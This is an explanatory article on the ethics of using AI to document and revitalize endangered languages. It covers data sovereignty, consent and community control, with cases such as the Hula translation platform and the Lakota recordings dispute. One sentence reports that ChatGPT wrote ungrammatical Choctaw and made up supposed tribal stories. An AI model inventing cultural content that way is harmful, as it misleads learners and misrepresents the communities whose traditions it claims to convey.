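# Using AI Ethically to Document and Revitalize Endangered Languages and Cultural Practices

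## Endangered languages, living traditions and what AI is used for

People speak or sign roughly 7,000 languages today, and nearly half are endangered. For some of these endangered languages, communities, archives, linguists and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe old recordings, translate, build synthetic voices and lessons, and document songs, dances and crafts. Most of the technology is the same as for English or Mandarin. The ethical difficulty arises largely because outsiders collected much of the existing material and often kept it.

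### How a language becomes endangered

Many people still start from the definition in UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), written by an expert group the agency convened. Under this definition, a language is in danger when its speakers stop using it, use it in fewer and fewer settings, and stop passing it on to the next generation. Passing it on matters most, because a child who never learned a language from her parents can hardly teach it to her own children. In *Assessing Endangerment* (2010), the linguists Lewis and Simons extended a scale that Joshua Fishman had built around this point. The *Endangered Languages* page of Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of the world's languages, describes the usual course, in which parents begin to speak only a second, more dominant language with their children and the heritage language gradually runs out of first-language speakers.

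Parents rarely make that choice freely. Governments and schools have punished people for speaking their languages and separated children from their parents, and some communities lost their speakers to massacre. The effects continue after the coercion ends. The UNESCO group observed that many Indigenous peoples came to associate their language with their low social position and gave it up in the hope of escaping discrimination or earning a living.

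*Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage et al., 2021) compared 6,511 spoken languages on 51 variables to identify predictors of endangerment. The strongest was having few first-language speakers. More years of schooling and denser roads were also associated with greater endangerment, while languages that bordered many other local languages were, if anything, safer. Bilingualism itself therefore does not seem to be the cause. However, the best model explained only 34% of the variation, and it relied on current figures, which barely reflect past massacres and child removals.

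UNESCO's group graded endangerment mainly by the age of the speakers:

| Grade | Label | Who uses the language |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safe | All ages, from children up |
| 4 | Unsafe | Some children in all settings, or all children in limited settings |
| 3 | Definitively endangered | Mostly the parents' generation and older |
| 2 | Severely endangered | Mostly the grandparents' generation and older |
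| 1 | Critically endangered | Very few people, mostly of the great-grandparents' generation |
| 0 | Extinct | Nobody |

The group warned against relying on this scale alone and listed eight other factors to use with it, including the number of speakers, their attitudes to the language and the quality of existing records. Many communities also dislike the scale's lowest label. Bromham and colleagues write "sleeping" instead, because many speakers of endangered languages prefer it, and the Endangered Languages Project, a nonprofit that publishes an online catalogue, has separate categories for "dormant" and "awakening" languages. The choice of word also matters in practice, because descendants can sometimes relearn a sleeping language from records.

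That catalogue covers 3,466 languages. Linguists at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa maintain and update it, according to the Endangered Languages Project's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025). Bromham and colleagues found fewer, about 2,400 languages, or 37% of their sample. Part of the gap is probably because they left out languages for which they lacked data, whereas the catalogue can include languages whose vitality is unknown.

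Forecasts differ more than counts do. The UNESCO group thought that dominant languages might replace about 90% of all languages by 2100. Bromham and colleagues projected their model forward and expect more than 1,500 languages to be lost by then without intervention. Their figure deserves more weight, since they criticize earlier predictions for lacking a rigorous statistical basis. The decline began before the modern era. *The collapse of the 'Tower of Babel'* (Criado, 2026) reports a study in *Science* that places the peak of linguistic diversity 1,000 to 3,000 years ago, when there were roughly ten times as many languages as today. Colonization and globalization later sped up the losses enormously.

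### Recording a language and keeping it in use

Language documentation means making a lasting record of a language through recordings, transcripts, dictionaries and grammars. Language revitalization means working to get more people to speak a language and to use it on more occasions. Communities often want both, but *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation* (2025), a paper on software for documentary linguists, points out that documentation is not inherently tied to revitalization.

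The Russian Empire drove Ubykh speakers out of the Caucasus in 1864, and most settled in what is now Turkey. In the twentieth century, linguists recorded Ubykh stories, published a dictionary and analysed the language's sound system, which has more than 80 consonants. Tevfik Esenç, the last fluent speaker, worked with them for years before he died in 1992. Students can still read a good deal of Ubykh, but no family speaks it at home.

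Revitalization can happen without an archive. Dorothy Cheruto, who took a course with the Endangered Languages Project, runs beading sessions in Kenya where Ogiek women and girls learn the Ogiek language and its medicinal knowledge while they work. The UNESCO group criticized UNESCO's own earlier Red Book project for gathering information about endangered languages without working with their speakers to keep them in use.

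Ogiek beading is also intangible cultural heritage. UNESCO's 2003 Convention uses this term for practices, expressions, knowledge and skills, such as songs or crafts, that a community recognizes as its own and passes on.

AI software that transcribes an archive's tapes helps document a language, but it helps revitalize the language only if people use the transcripts to learn it. Learners also need teachers, time and people to talk to.

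### The jobs people give to AI

Sunaŵi, a wiki about responsible AI in endangered-language work that grew out of a June 2026 workshop, includes the complaint that "AI" is too broad a term to be useful in this field. People picture very different things when they hear it, and low-risk tools attract criticism that applies to other systems.

Speech recognition turns a recording into text. Annotation software adds information to that text, for instance by splitting a long word into its meaningful parts and labelling each one. Translation systems convert sentences between the endangered language and a larger one. Text generators produce new text, from the next word on a phone keyboard to a whole story. Speech synthesis turns text into audio. Teaching tools combine several of these functions. For performance and craft, people use cameras, motion sensors and audio software to record how a dancer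 moves or how a singer shapes a phrase.

AI products described as speaking an Indigenous language can work in different ways. Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* describes the Skobot, a shoulder-mounted robot that the Anishinaabe roboticist Danielle Boyer designed for children. When a child asks how to say a word, a model interprets the question and the robot plays a matching prerecorded clip of a real child speaking. A general chatbot instead composes its own sentences. The computer scientist Jacqueline Brixey told the magazine that ChatGPT's Choctaw was ungrammatical and that it made up supposed tribal stories.

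### Models, training data and fine-tuning

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which are set by training on examples called training data. For speech recognition, these are usually recordings with correct transcripts. The model transcribes a clip, a scoring rule measures how far the result is from the correct transcript, and the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many clips. Nobody has to write out the grammar of the language, but a model tends to perform badly on whatever its examples leave out, such as a dialect or the speech of very old people.

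Training a model from scratch takes far more examples than most endangered languages have, so developers usually start with a base model that has already been trained on large amounts of data, often from many languages. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small dataset, such as a few hours of speech in one language. The base model already captures a good deal about human speech in general, so the small dataset mainly has to supply what is particular to the new language. *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* (Tanner and Kerry, 2025) gives the example of researchers in Jakarta who fine-tuned XLS-R, a speech model from Meta, on recordings of the Orang Rimba, an Indigenous people of Indonesia.

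Speech collections for endangered languages are far smaller than the datasets used to train large speech models. Meta trained XLS-R on about 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, and OpenAI trained the first version of its speech recognizer Whisper on 680,000 hours. *Oral to Web* (2026) presents a new corpus of the languages of Bangladesh, for which the team collected 309 minutes of Marma, one of the larger endangered languages in the collection, and 64 minutes of Gurkhali. XLS-R's training data are about 85,000 times as long as the Marma recordings. The team collected the most audio for languages with many speakers living close together, and much less for critically endangered languages with elderly or scattered speakers.

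A few hours of transcribed audio is typical because each hour takes a lot of work. Somebody has to find a speaker who is willing and well enough, record her, and then find a person who knows the language to write down what she said. Large companies gather subtitled English audio from the internet, but hardly any such audio exists for most endangered languages.

Text is scarce too. Many of these languages have no agreed orthography, or have one that few people use. Commercial translation systems for English and Spanish are trained on millions of sentence pairs, whereas for many small languages the longest translated text is the New Testament, at just under 8,000 verses. Researchers who fine-tuned models for Nheengatu, an Indigenous language of Brazil, used Bible translations made mainly by colonial priests, and the output often sounded archaic. A language's structure can also make a small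 text less useful for training. In Mi'kmaq, a language of Atlantic Canada, a single word can carry the meaning of an English sentence, so a few thousand sentences contain many words that occur only once.

Fine-tuning eases this shortage but does not remove it. It also means that a small collection, such as five hours of clear, transcribed speech, can now be the basis of a working product. Such collections were once of interest mainly to linguists and the speakers' relatives.

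### Why communities distrust outside collectors

In 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy stories and songs on wax cylinders. Some were sacred and not meant for outsiders. The cylinders are among the oldest surviving ethnographic sound recordings. Smithsonian magazine reports that the local tribes had no access to them for nearly a century.

The law has generally favoured the collector. In many countries, the copyright in a sound recording belongs at first to whoever made the recording, usually the person who ran the machine or their employer, and not to the singer. An archive that receives the tapes then sets the conditions for hearing them, so a singer's grandchildren may need the archive's permission to listen.

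In a more recent dispute, the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe was in court in late 2024 with an educational materials company over recordings of Lakota speakers. The tribe alleged that the company had kept and profited from elders' recordings without proper consent or tribal ownership, and had then asked for more money when the tribe wanted access.

AI has given companies a new reason to want recordings. Te Hiku Media, a small Māori radio station in New Zealand, turned down $45 an hour from the translation company Lionbridge for work on hundreds of hours of Māori audio, arguing that Māori people should be the ones to profit from their language. Meta has invited partners to contribute speech and text in exchange for technical workshops, and promises to release the resulting models for free. Tanner and Kerry think it is unclear whether the communities will be able to access the collected data. A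 free model has some value, but a community that has already lost one set of recordings has reason to ask who will hold the next, and the contributors to Sunaŵi call such mistrust "earned".

### Data sovereignty, consent and the OCAP, FAIR and CARE principles

By 2003, the UNESCO group had reported that speakers were demanding informed consent, a veto, and a say in how researchers distribute their results. Indigenous organizations and their allies have since turned such demands into a small set of standards.

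Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, their languages and their lands, whoever holds the data. Tahu Kukutai and John Taylor brought the term into wide use with a book they edited in 2016, after a 2015 meeting in Canberra. The last clause of the definition matters most because so much of the material is in museums and on servers that belong to others.

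Free, prior and informed consent means that a people, as well as the individuals involved, agrees to a project before it begins, without pressure and with full information. Its main source is the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2007 after more than two decades of work by Indigenous representatives and governments. The Declaration also calls on states to provide redress for cultural property taken without such consent. Because it is not a treaty, it does not by itself legally bind archives or companies.

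OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession, the First Nations principles for data in Canada. A steering committee for a First Nations and Inuit health survey drew them up in 1998, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre now manages them. Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns its information, much as a person owns personal information. Control extends to every stage of research, and access applies wherever the data are held. Possession means physical custody, which is the most reliable way to secure the other three.

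Archives and research funders, meanwhile, were adopting a standard with different aims. Mark Wilkinson and colleagues published the FAIR principles in 2016 to make scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable by people and software. In practice this means permanent identifiers, good catalogue entries, common file formats and clear licences. People often cite FAIR in support of open data, but it does not require that data be open to everyone and has no provision about who should decide who gets access.

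The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) fill that gap. An Indigenous data sovereignty group within the international Research Data Alliance drafted them, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance released them in 2019. The drafters meant CARE to work alongside FAIR, and the two are often compatible, since a community must be able to find recordings to govern them.

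FAIR and CARE can still conflict. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist whose tribal language is Owens Valley Paiute, told Smithsonian magazine that his tribe tells certain stories only in winter. An archive could satisfy FAIR by putting a recording of such a story online with a flawless catalogue entry and a licence for reuse, but anyone could then download it in July. Under CARE, the tribe would have the authority to close the file until winter or keep it offline altogether.

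## Deciding whether to use AI, and who has the authority to decide

A people's authority over its data includes the choice of whether to use AI at all. That choice is easier before a company offers a product, because people can start with what their language needs. A sensible order is to state the goal, identify the obstacles, compare AI with other uses of the same money and speakers' time, and choose a tool only if AI looks best.

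### Beginning with the goal

*Check Before You Tech* (2020) advises people who run community language programs to ask what their goal is, how the technology would meet it, and whether they have considered solutions without technology. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, which wrote it, is a public corporation that supports First Nations languages, arts and heritage in British Columbia. It gives the example of an online dictionary, which may help fluent teachers and advanced learners but will not get beginners speaking. The goal therefore has to be specific enough to rule out most products, such as "ten young parents who can put a child to bed in the language" rather than "save the language."

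Coleman (2025), in *Community Voices on Digital Tools for Owens Valley Paiute*, surveyed 36 members and affiliates of his own language community online over two weeks to find out what hinders learners. Most were beginners. Respondents reported having little time, too few materials and no clear place to start. Software can supply materials and a sequence of lessons, but it can't give learners more time. Respondents were keen on games, help with building sentences, self-paced courses and translation tools, and also stressed privacy, cultural oversight and community control. The survey is weak evidence about the whole community, since an online survey about digital tools probably attracts people who already like them.

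The main alternatives to AI bring people together in person. In a master-apprentice pair, a fluent speaker and a learner go about everyday activities in the language. The model began in California, after a suggestion by the Karuk speaker Julian Lang. In British Columbia, the First Peoples' Cultural Council offers up to $21,000 a year for 300 hours of immersion, or about $70 an hour, for up to three years. The program started in 2008 with 12 teams working on 11 languages. The Council reports that they did very well, but it is assessing a program it funds. Kitsumkalum, a First Nation in the province, advertises the related Youth Empowered Speakers Program to its members. That program pays up to $32,320 per team, and one of its streams is for students training to teach in immersion schools, where children learn ordinary subjects through the language.

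An AI project needs programmers trained in machine learning, fast computers or rented access to them, and many examples, according to the Advancing Indigenous Language Technologies Project (2025), based at the University of Arizona. These examples must come from speakers, whose time is often scarcer than money. In 2022, more than 60% of British Columbia's fluent First Nations speakers were 65 or older, as Feakins (2026) reports in *AI is helping bring Indigenous languages back from the brink*. An elder who spends 300 hours correcting transcripts for a speech model could have used those hours for a year of sessions with an apprentice.

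AI is sometimes the better choice. In 2017, the linguist Daisy Rosenblum recorded elders speaking Kwak'wala, a language of British Columbia, and an hour of conversation could take days to transcribe and translate. Fluent elders have also had to do much of the proofreading of old Kwak'wala manuscripts. Rosenblum is adapting software that reads handwriting, hoping that those elders can go back to teaching.

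A community should test whether an AI tool saves time before relying on it. In *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation*, three linguists each tried a model that labels the meaningful parts of words on about 25 sentences. All three thought that working from scratch would have been easier and faster than correcting the model's labels, including the linguist who worked on Arapaho, for which the model scored 79 out of 100 on a variant of chrF, a measure of overlap with a correct answer. Three people is a tiny sample, but a language program could run a trial of that size itself.

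If AI is still an option after the comparison, most of the Council's remaining questions are practical. Will the tool work offline, on phones that people own, and in the language's writing system? What will it cost each year, and who will maintain it? If the community changes provider, will it get its data back in a usable format?

Sara Child's experience shows why the provider's commitment matters. In 2023 the organization behind the nature app iNaturalist asked Child, a Kwakiutl educator, for a list of plant names in Kwak'wala. After she compiled the list, the organization told her it could not upload the data.

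### Questions to put to a company

In June 2026, the Council published more specific guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, which it wrote with the Endangered Languages Project and Aidan Pine, a researcher at the National Research Council of Canada. The guidance advises communities not to rush into partnerships, and to vet every request for data, publish terms of use, and protect online material against scraping, the automated copying of whole websites.

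Pine and the two organizations warn that a company may show its tool working in English, but they know of no Indigenous language for which most kinds of AI can yet reach that quality. Overselling does harm even when nobody buys the tool, because it draws funding and attention away from the slower work that keeps people speaking their languages.

The guidance includes ten questions for technology companies:

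1. What does the company intend, and how does it obtain consent?
2. Where did its training data come from?
3. Whom did it consult before building and releasing models?
4. Do its policies fit OCAP, FAIR and CARE?
5. Is it building lasting relationships with communities?
6. How does it test quality, and do its reviewers have a mandate from their community?
7. Who weighs the risks against the benefits?
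8. How does it prevent harm and respond to objections?
9. How does it pay communities and share the benefits?
10. What is its record on Indigenous languages?

A good answer to the third question names the body the company consulted, gives the date, and describes something that changed as a result. In one documented case that fell short, Meta built speech synthesis for four Indigenous languages of Canada from recordings scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, a provider of audio Bibles, apparently against the provider's terms. It released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. According to the guidance, Meta employees reported that they had not consulted any Indigenous communities or speakers beforehand.

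A company could reasonably answer the sixth question by saying that fluent reviewers, chosen by the community's language authority, try the tool on everyday sentences and can block its release. An average score across hundreds of languages would be a poor answer, because the tool can do very badly in one language without much effect on the average. Citing "native speakers" whom nobody appointed would also be a poor answer, because someone fluent enough to catch a wrong verb ending may have no right to approve the publication of another family's story.

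For the eighth question, the community should look for a named person who will take a faulty tool offline, and a right to stop its release. A promise to fix problems in the next version helps much less if the company has already published the model under an open licence, because other people will have copies. Pine and the two organizations ask companies not to release models or data openly without clear consent from a community language authority. Companies have no duty to answer these questions, so the community should get the most important answers written into a contract.

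### Five levels of community involvement

Even a company with good answers may be offering a project that it started and will run. Organizers describe very different kinds of projects as "community-based". In *Vavanagi*, Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) try to classify them by asking who starts the project, who shapes its goals and methods, who leads the daily work, and who owns and controls the data. They combine the answers into five levels and place several earlier projects on the scale.

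| Level | What the community does | Languages of the projects placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consulted | Gives advice, for instance before launch; outsiders do the rest | None listed |
| 2. Engaged | Contributes data or feedback; outsiders plan and control the work | Aromanian, Khinalug |
| 3. Leads operations | Runs the daily work on a design from outside | Meher and Woirata |
| 4. Shapes the design | Substantially changes the goals, methods and outputs of a project that began outside | Tsuut'ina, Ladin, Nafsan |
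| 5. Initiates and governs | Starts, designs and runs the project, and governs the data | Hula |

A single number can summarize the four answers only if they rise together. Olewale and colleagues think they usually do, because outsiders who start a project tend to keep control of its design and then its operation. One exception is First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), co-founded by the Northern Cheyenne computer scientist Michael Running Wolf. It works only with communities that approach it, but it aims to build technology that will serve many languages, so part of the design authority presumably stays outside each community. The scale has no level for a project that a community starts and others largely design. Even the Ladin and Nafsan projects fit Level 4 only loosely, because projects at that level are defined as starting outside the community, and Olewale and colleagues record the initiative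 for both as shared. Writing down the four answers separately is safer than relying on the total.

### The Hula project

Hula, also called Vula'a, is an Austronesian language with about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea. Members of a WhatsApp group about the language were discussing a long-running Bible translation and wondered whether AI could speed it up. They would need a large set of translated sentences, so one member, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, used AI coding assistants to build Vavanagi, a platform for collecting them.

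An administrator loads English sentences, and translators write Hula versions and can add recordings. Reviewers check each translation for clarity, cultural appropriateness and consistency, and return any that have problems, with comments. So far 77 translators and 4 reviewers have produced 12,124 sentence pairs. They finished the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and the next 1,500 in three days. The reviewers approved 91% of sentences after a single translation, which Olewale and colleagues take as a sign that translators and reviewers agree about quality. It could also mean that the reviewers checked lightly, since each had about 3,000 sentences to review.

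The technology has cost less than US$20, including the web address. Translators, mostly in the village, earn 0.10 kina a sentence from a prize pool, to which Hula people in the towns give 10 to 100 kina each. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina, or roughly 16 kina per translator on average. The US$20 doesn't include this labour, and the project is cheap mostly because its members work for free or for very little.

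Level 5 seems right for who started, designed and runs the project, but data governance is a little less clear-cut. The community decides who may use the records, but they are stored in Firebase, a commercial database service owned by Google, so the community does not have the physical custody that OCAP would count as possession. The team scored its own project. All three authors list the Hula community as an affiliation, and two also list the University of Melbourne.

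A high level on the scale does not guarantee that members outside the leading group agree, because the scale concerns how authority is divided between a community and outsiders, and any member's decision counts as the community's. In the Hula case, the reviewers are the administrators of the WhatsApp group, and the translators belong to it. They amount to less than 1% of speakers. Eight translators answered a survey, but it was about how easy the platform was to use. A Hula speaker who has no smartphone, or who dislikes the idea of training AI on the language, may have no obvious way to object.

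There is no sign that such people object, and a WhatsApp group may well be more open than a church committee or a ministry. But the scale cannot settle the matter, so anyone using it should also ask how the reviewers got their role, who can replace them, and who would sign the agreement if a company offered to buy the sentences.

### When a community is divided

Views on whether to use AI often differ by age. Rising Voices' *Who decides if and how AI is used?* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop in Chiapas, Mexico, attended by fifteen digital activists for Mayan languages. They feared that AI, with most of its content in English, would make young people even less interested in Mayan languages, but they were also curious about using it in primary schools.

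A tool's design can favour one generation. Many Hula elders are more fluent than their grandchildren but less comfortable writing the language, so a platform that accepts only text leaves most of the translating to younger people. The Hula team added voice recording partly for this reason, and plans to accept spoken translations without text, which a second person, usually younger, would transcribe.

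The 18 Kwakwaka'wakw nations, which had about 3,600 people between them in 2016, share the Kwak'wala language, but families pass down stories within their own lines. Rosenblum's software is learning to read roughly 8,500 pages of manuscripts that the ethnologist George Hunt and the anthropologist Franz Boas compiled between 1898 and 1931 and that ended up at Columbia University in New York. One nation's council can hardly approve the use of these manuscripts on behalf of the other 17, and all 18 together might still lack the right to release a family's story. One workable approach is to ask permission from whoever holds the right, which means the nations for a word list or spelling tool and the family for its story.

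Emigrants may want different things from the people who stayed. Hula speakers in the towns use the language less and have more money, so they donate while villagers translate. Olewale and colleagues see this as sharing ownership, which is plausible at donations of 10 to 100 kina. The arrangement would be harder to defend if donors began to choose what the villagers translated. Emigrants also tend to be easier for a company to reach, but the company should not treat their enthusiasm for a translation app as the village's agreement.

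Pine and the two organizations rely on a "community language authority" to give consent. Many First Nations have a council or language department that can act as one. Speakers scattered across several towns or countries may have nothing similar, and a company that cannot find an authority may be tempted to treat the first friendly speaker as one. Where no such body exists, it is more honest to describe a dictionary, for example, as the work of its twelve contributors than as the work of the whole community. It also makes sense to begin with work that people can undo, such as a private word list, and to delay a public voice model until somebody can take responsibility for it.

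*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026), a critical review in *AI & Society*, examines government-led projects and collaborations with large technology companies for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut. It applies the idea of data colonialism, which holds that companies and states extract data from people much as colonial powers extracted land and labour. The review finds that some practices in these projects repeat colonial patterns, while others strengthen communities. It concludes that ethical AI and meaningful revitalization both depend on real community agency and strict adherence to Indigenous data sovereignty.

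The four cases differ widely in how well a state can represent a language's speakers. Ireland has its own government, though most of its citizens mainly use English. Nunavut, whose government worked with Microsoft on Inuktitut, has an Inuit majority. Most people in Paraguay speak Guaraní, including many who are not Indigenous, so a ministry there can represent Guaraní speakers without representing the Guaraní peoples, some of whom live in Bolivia. The review's conclusion about ethics is easier to accept than its conclusion about revitalization, which would need evidence on whether more people ended up speaking the languages. All four languages have far more speakers or public support than Hula or Owens Valley Paiute.

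The June 2026 Sunaŵi workshop dealt with disagreement in a modest way that other groups could copy. Coleman organized it at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles with a $50,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation. More than 60 people came for three days, including Indigenous community members, linguists, archivists, teachers and staff of AI companies. In Sunaŵi's *The Workshop*, Coleman explains that part of the motivation came from his time as a graduate student, when he found a grammar of his tribe's language behind a university paywall and discovered that his great-great-grandmother had supplied most of its data. None of the relatives he asked knew the grammar existed. He thinks that language documentation has since become much more community-centred, but that AI research is still largely extractive.

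The participants could not agree on whether particular tools were good or bad overall. According to Sunaŵi's *Examples*, they found it much easier to agree on narrower statements, such as that consulting speakers before publication had been right, or that releasing a tool without documentation had been a mistake. The wiki's entry on *Yaduha*, Coleman's own translation system for Owens Valley Paiute, makes similarly narrow judgments. It credits the project with sending only public vocabulary and grammar to outside models, and lists as a drawback that nobody yet knows how well the system serves learners. A divided community could likewise approve a spelling checker this year and postpone a decision on a chatbot.

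### The argument over refusing AI

Some people would turn down most of this technology. Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist in Australia who spent thirty years building technology for endangered languages, makes the most developed case for doing so. In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (Bird, 2024), he divides the world's languages into about 500 institutional ones, with standard spelling and schooling, and about 6,500 oral ones. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Speakers of an oral language generally use a larger "contact" language with outsiders. Within the community, they ask elders for information and teach children through stories.

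Bird therefore argues that speech recognition and machine translation should serve the contact languages, including their local varieties. Extending these technologies to oral languages means collecting recordings and detaching them from the places and relationships that give them meaning. The results will still be poor because the datasets are small and unstandardized, and companies will then tell the speakers to hand over more data.

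Bird's alternative comes from Kabulwarnamyo, a Kunwinjku-speaking settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia. After a senior elder approved the route, Bird walked it with eight residents in turn, stopping at 18 places and recording each resident's explanations in Kunwinjku. The recordings total 1 hour and 41 minutes and stay in the community. A newcomer can make sense of them only by standing in the right spot and asking people for help. Residents who had avoided Bird's earlier projects were eager to join this one. The evidence is Bird's account of his own work and includes no measure of how much later newcomers learned, but it shows that recording can continue when extractive research is refused.

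Others share parts of this view. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, used surveys and group discussions to study Indigenous people's views of AI. It found that they had limited trust in AI and were often clearly willing to refuse it. The activists in Chiapas wanted a pause because they thought people should understand AI before anyone runs workshops encouraging them to use it. They also pointed out that a language survives because people speak it to each other. The June guidance adds an environmental reason, since data centres need electricity and Indigenous peoples in Quebec have lost land to hydroelectric dams.

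The weak point in Bird's argument is the figure of 6,500, because some of those communities want the tools he would keep from them. The Hula group began with written translation and plans a voice-enabled translation app for use in markets, and Coleman's respondents asked for translation software. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024), a study of language technology for Indigenous communities, cites earlier work by Bird to argue that assuming all communities want the same technologies disempowers them. The same point applies to assuming that none of them wants speech recognition. Bird is more convincing when he says that technologists should ask, in each place, what the language is and what it does there.

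The usual argument against refusing AI is that refusal leaves its development and use to outsiders. Child argues that Indigenous people must control the next wave of technology if they are to escape the damage done by the last ones. *It's Never Going To Be A Non-Issue* (2026), a webinar by the Indigenous Data Alliance, makes a similar case on the grounds that AI "won't wait for permission", and recommends safer data storage and small models that run offline on data the community controls. At the Sunaŵi workshop, Kiana Maillet of the Lone Pine Paiute-Shoshone Tribe asked outsiders to provide technology, training and support, then let communities do the work themselves.

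The Meta case supports only part of this reply. It confirms that outsiders may build a model whatever a community decides. But Meta took its recordings from a Bible publisher, so building its own speech synthesizer would not have protected a community. Building a tool gives people an alternative to the outsiders' version and the expertise to criticize it, but it can also create a clean, well-labelled dataset that others may want to scrape. The prospect of outside models is therefore a strong reason to learn about AI and secure existing recordings, and a weaker reason to build anything. A community that refuses AI altogether still has to find out who holds its recordings and on what terms.

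## Obtaining consent for new and old recordings

A single signed page often sets the terms for using an old recording. On July 19, 2007, the Lakota speaker Lyle Noisy Hawk signed one for the Lakota Language Consortium, a nonprofit that publishes dictionaries and teaching materials. In return for payment, he gave the consortium "unrestricted permission" to copyright, use and publish the recordings in all current or future formats. Read literally, that permission covers training a speech model, though presumably nobody at the signing had that use in mind.

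### The Lakota dispute

The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe is suing the consortium over elders' recordings. The consortium's linguistic director, Jan Ullrich, began working with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent Standing Rock elder, in 2005. After she died in 2020, her grandson Ray looked for every recording of her. According to Ray's account in *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* (Schafer, 2024), Ullrich said he could not share the consortium's recordings without a grant. Ray began posting his own lessons online, based on what his grandmother had taught him, and received a copyright notice. Nobody can hold copyright in a language, but the consortium owns the teaching materials it made with the elders' help.

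The tribe banned the Lakota Language Consortium from its lands in May 2022. In October 2024, the tribal council voted to sue for recordings of the tribe's citizens and for works derived from them. In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed with the tribal court in May, the consortium argues, among other things, that the contract claims are older than the tribe's six-year limit and that the tribe's Cultural Resource Code, enacted in 2015, cannot apply to earlier conduct.

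Under the Code, cultural resources found on tribal lands belong to the tribe, and the definition of such resources may include oral history and the Lakota language. The consortium argues that if the definition covers these interviews, no tribal member could sell a written version of a traditional story, or dub a film into Lakota for profit, without the council's permission. It maintains that the speakers made private agreements about their own work. According to the tribe's complaint, the consortium paid elders up to $50 an hour.

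This worry is reasonable, because a rule meant to restrain outsiders could easily end up restraining elders. But it supports only the speakers' right to license their own words and voices. It doesn't show that a speaker could sign away a story that other people also hold, or that anyone explained what "unrestricted" might come to include. The consortium also says it sent the tribe 12 recordings in October 2022, with an irrevocable, royalty-free licence. The tribe wants the derived works as well. There is no public sign of a ruling yet.

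Even a perfect agreement with Standing Rock would not amount to the consent of all Lakota people, because Lakota speakers do not all side with Standing Rock. When the consortium tried to get the teaching licences of Ray Taken Alive and his wife revoked, nine tribes wrote in support of the couple, who kept their licences. The Oglala Sioux Tribe did not write. It had previously supported the consortium, which works with three schools on the Pine Ridge Reservation.

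In a statement that Myles reproduces in *Uŋktómi & the Copyrights of the Dakota/Lakota Language*, Ray Taken Alive says he wants outsiders who profit from the language to pay royalties to elders and communities. *Speaking Authorship*, a law review article on joint authorship, notes that other outsiders have recorded Native speakers and then claimed sole copyright in the resulting teaching materials. *Not always about you* (2022), a paper on building technology with speakers of endangered languages, describes a simpler remedy. Master speakers want at least shared copyright over all the data, and their descendants would inherit that right. If Delores Taken Alive had held it, her grandson would probably not have needed the consortium's permission to hear recordings of her.

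### One permission for each use

A single signature is not enough, partly because it covers very different uses. Archiving means keeping a copy safe and deciding who may hear it, and does not have to involve AI. A transcript is much easier to search and copy than audio, and using an online transcription service also means sending it the audio. A model trained on the recordings may stay on one computer in a language office.

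Releasing the data goes further, since it gives strangers the recordings themselves. Strangers can also copy a released model and fine-tune it for purposes the speaker never heard of. With speech synthesis, they can make her appear to say things she never said. A speaker might accept the first three uses and refuse the others, or allow her voice in a children's dictionary but keep her stories out of any model.

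A form with six boxes to tick makes these choices look more independent than they are. Anyone who downloads clear audio with an accurate transcript can train a model on it and imitate the voice, so agreeing to open release comes close to agreeing to everything else on the form. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), for example, built speech synthesis data for 37 languages from scripture recordings on a platform whose licence allows reuse. The licence deals with copyright, which is a separate question from whether the people who read the scriptures aloud expected a synthetic version of their voices. Before a consent form asks about open release, it should explain that release makes training and voice imitation possible.

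A speaker can't give informed consent to a model that doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows how well it will work or who will want it. In their June 2026 guidance, Pine and the two organizations call for "free, prior, informed and continued consent", which includes asking again before anyone distributes a model, its training data or synthetic speech. By then the speaker can try the model herself. But asking repeatedly takes up elders' time, and some will die between stages, so the first conversation should also settle who will answer for the speaker later. If a speaker changes her mind, how much she can recover depends on licences and on how many copies exist.

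*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) objects to the assumption that every ethical discussion must end in fixed norms, because such norms can reduce a people's collective institutions to an individual matter. Research consent forms often do this unintentionally, because they have signature lines for the participant and the researcher but none for a family or clan.

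### A consent record for one story

Suppose a woman of 74 records a 30-minute story at her community's language office. From 9:10 to 11:30 she sings a song that belongs to her mother's family. From 17:00 to 19:45 she tells a passage that only members of her clan may hear. A short record of who agreed to what might look like this:

| Use | Rest of the story | Family song | Clan passage |
|---|---|---|---|
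| Archiving | Yes, open to the community (narrator) | Yes, for the family only (narrator and family) | Yes, as a sealed copy for the clan (narrator and clan) |
| Transcription | Yes, with offline software (narrator) | Yes, by hand, by a relative (narrator and family) | No (clan) |
| Training a model | Yes, for speech recognition only (narrator and language authority) | No (family) | No (clan) |
| Releasing the data | Not now; ask again in two years (narrator and language authority) | No (family) | No (clan) |
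| Releasing the model | Ask once there is a model to try (narrator and language authority) | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Synthesizing the voice | No (narrator) | No (narrator) | No (narrator) |

Everyone with a right in part of a recording has to agree before that part is used. The narrator cannot license the song merely because she sang it, and the council cannot approve a synthetic copy of her voice without her consent, even if it would be useful in the school.

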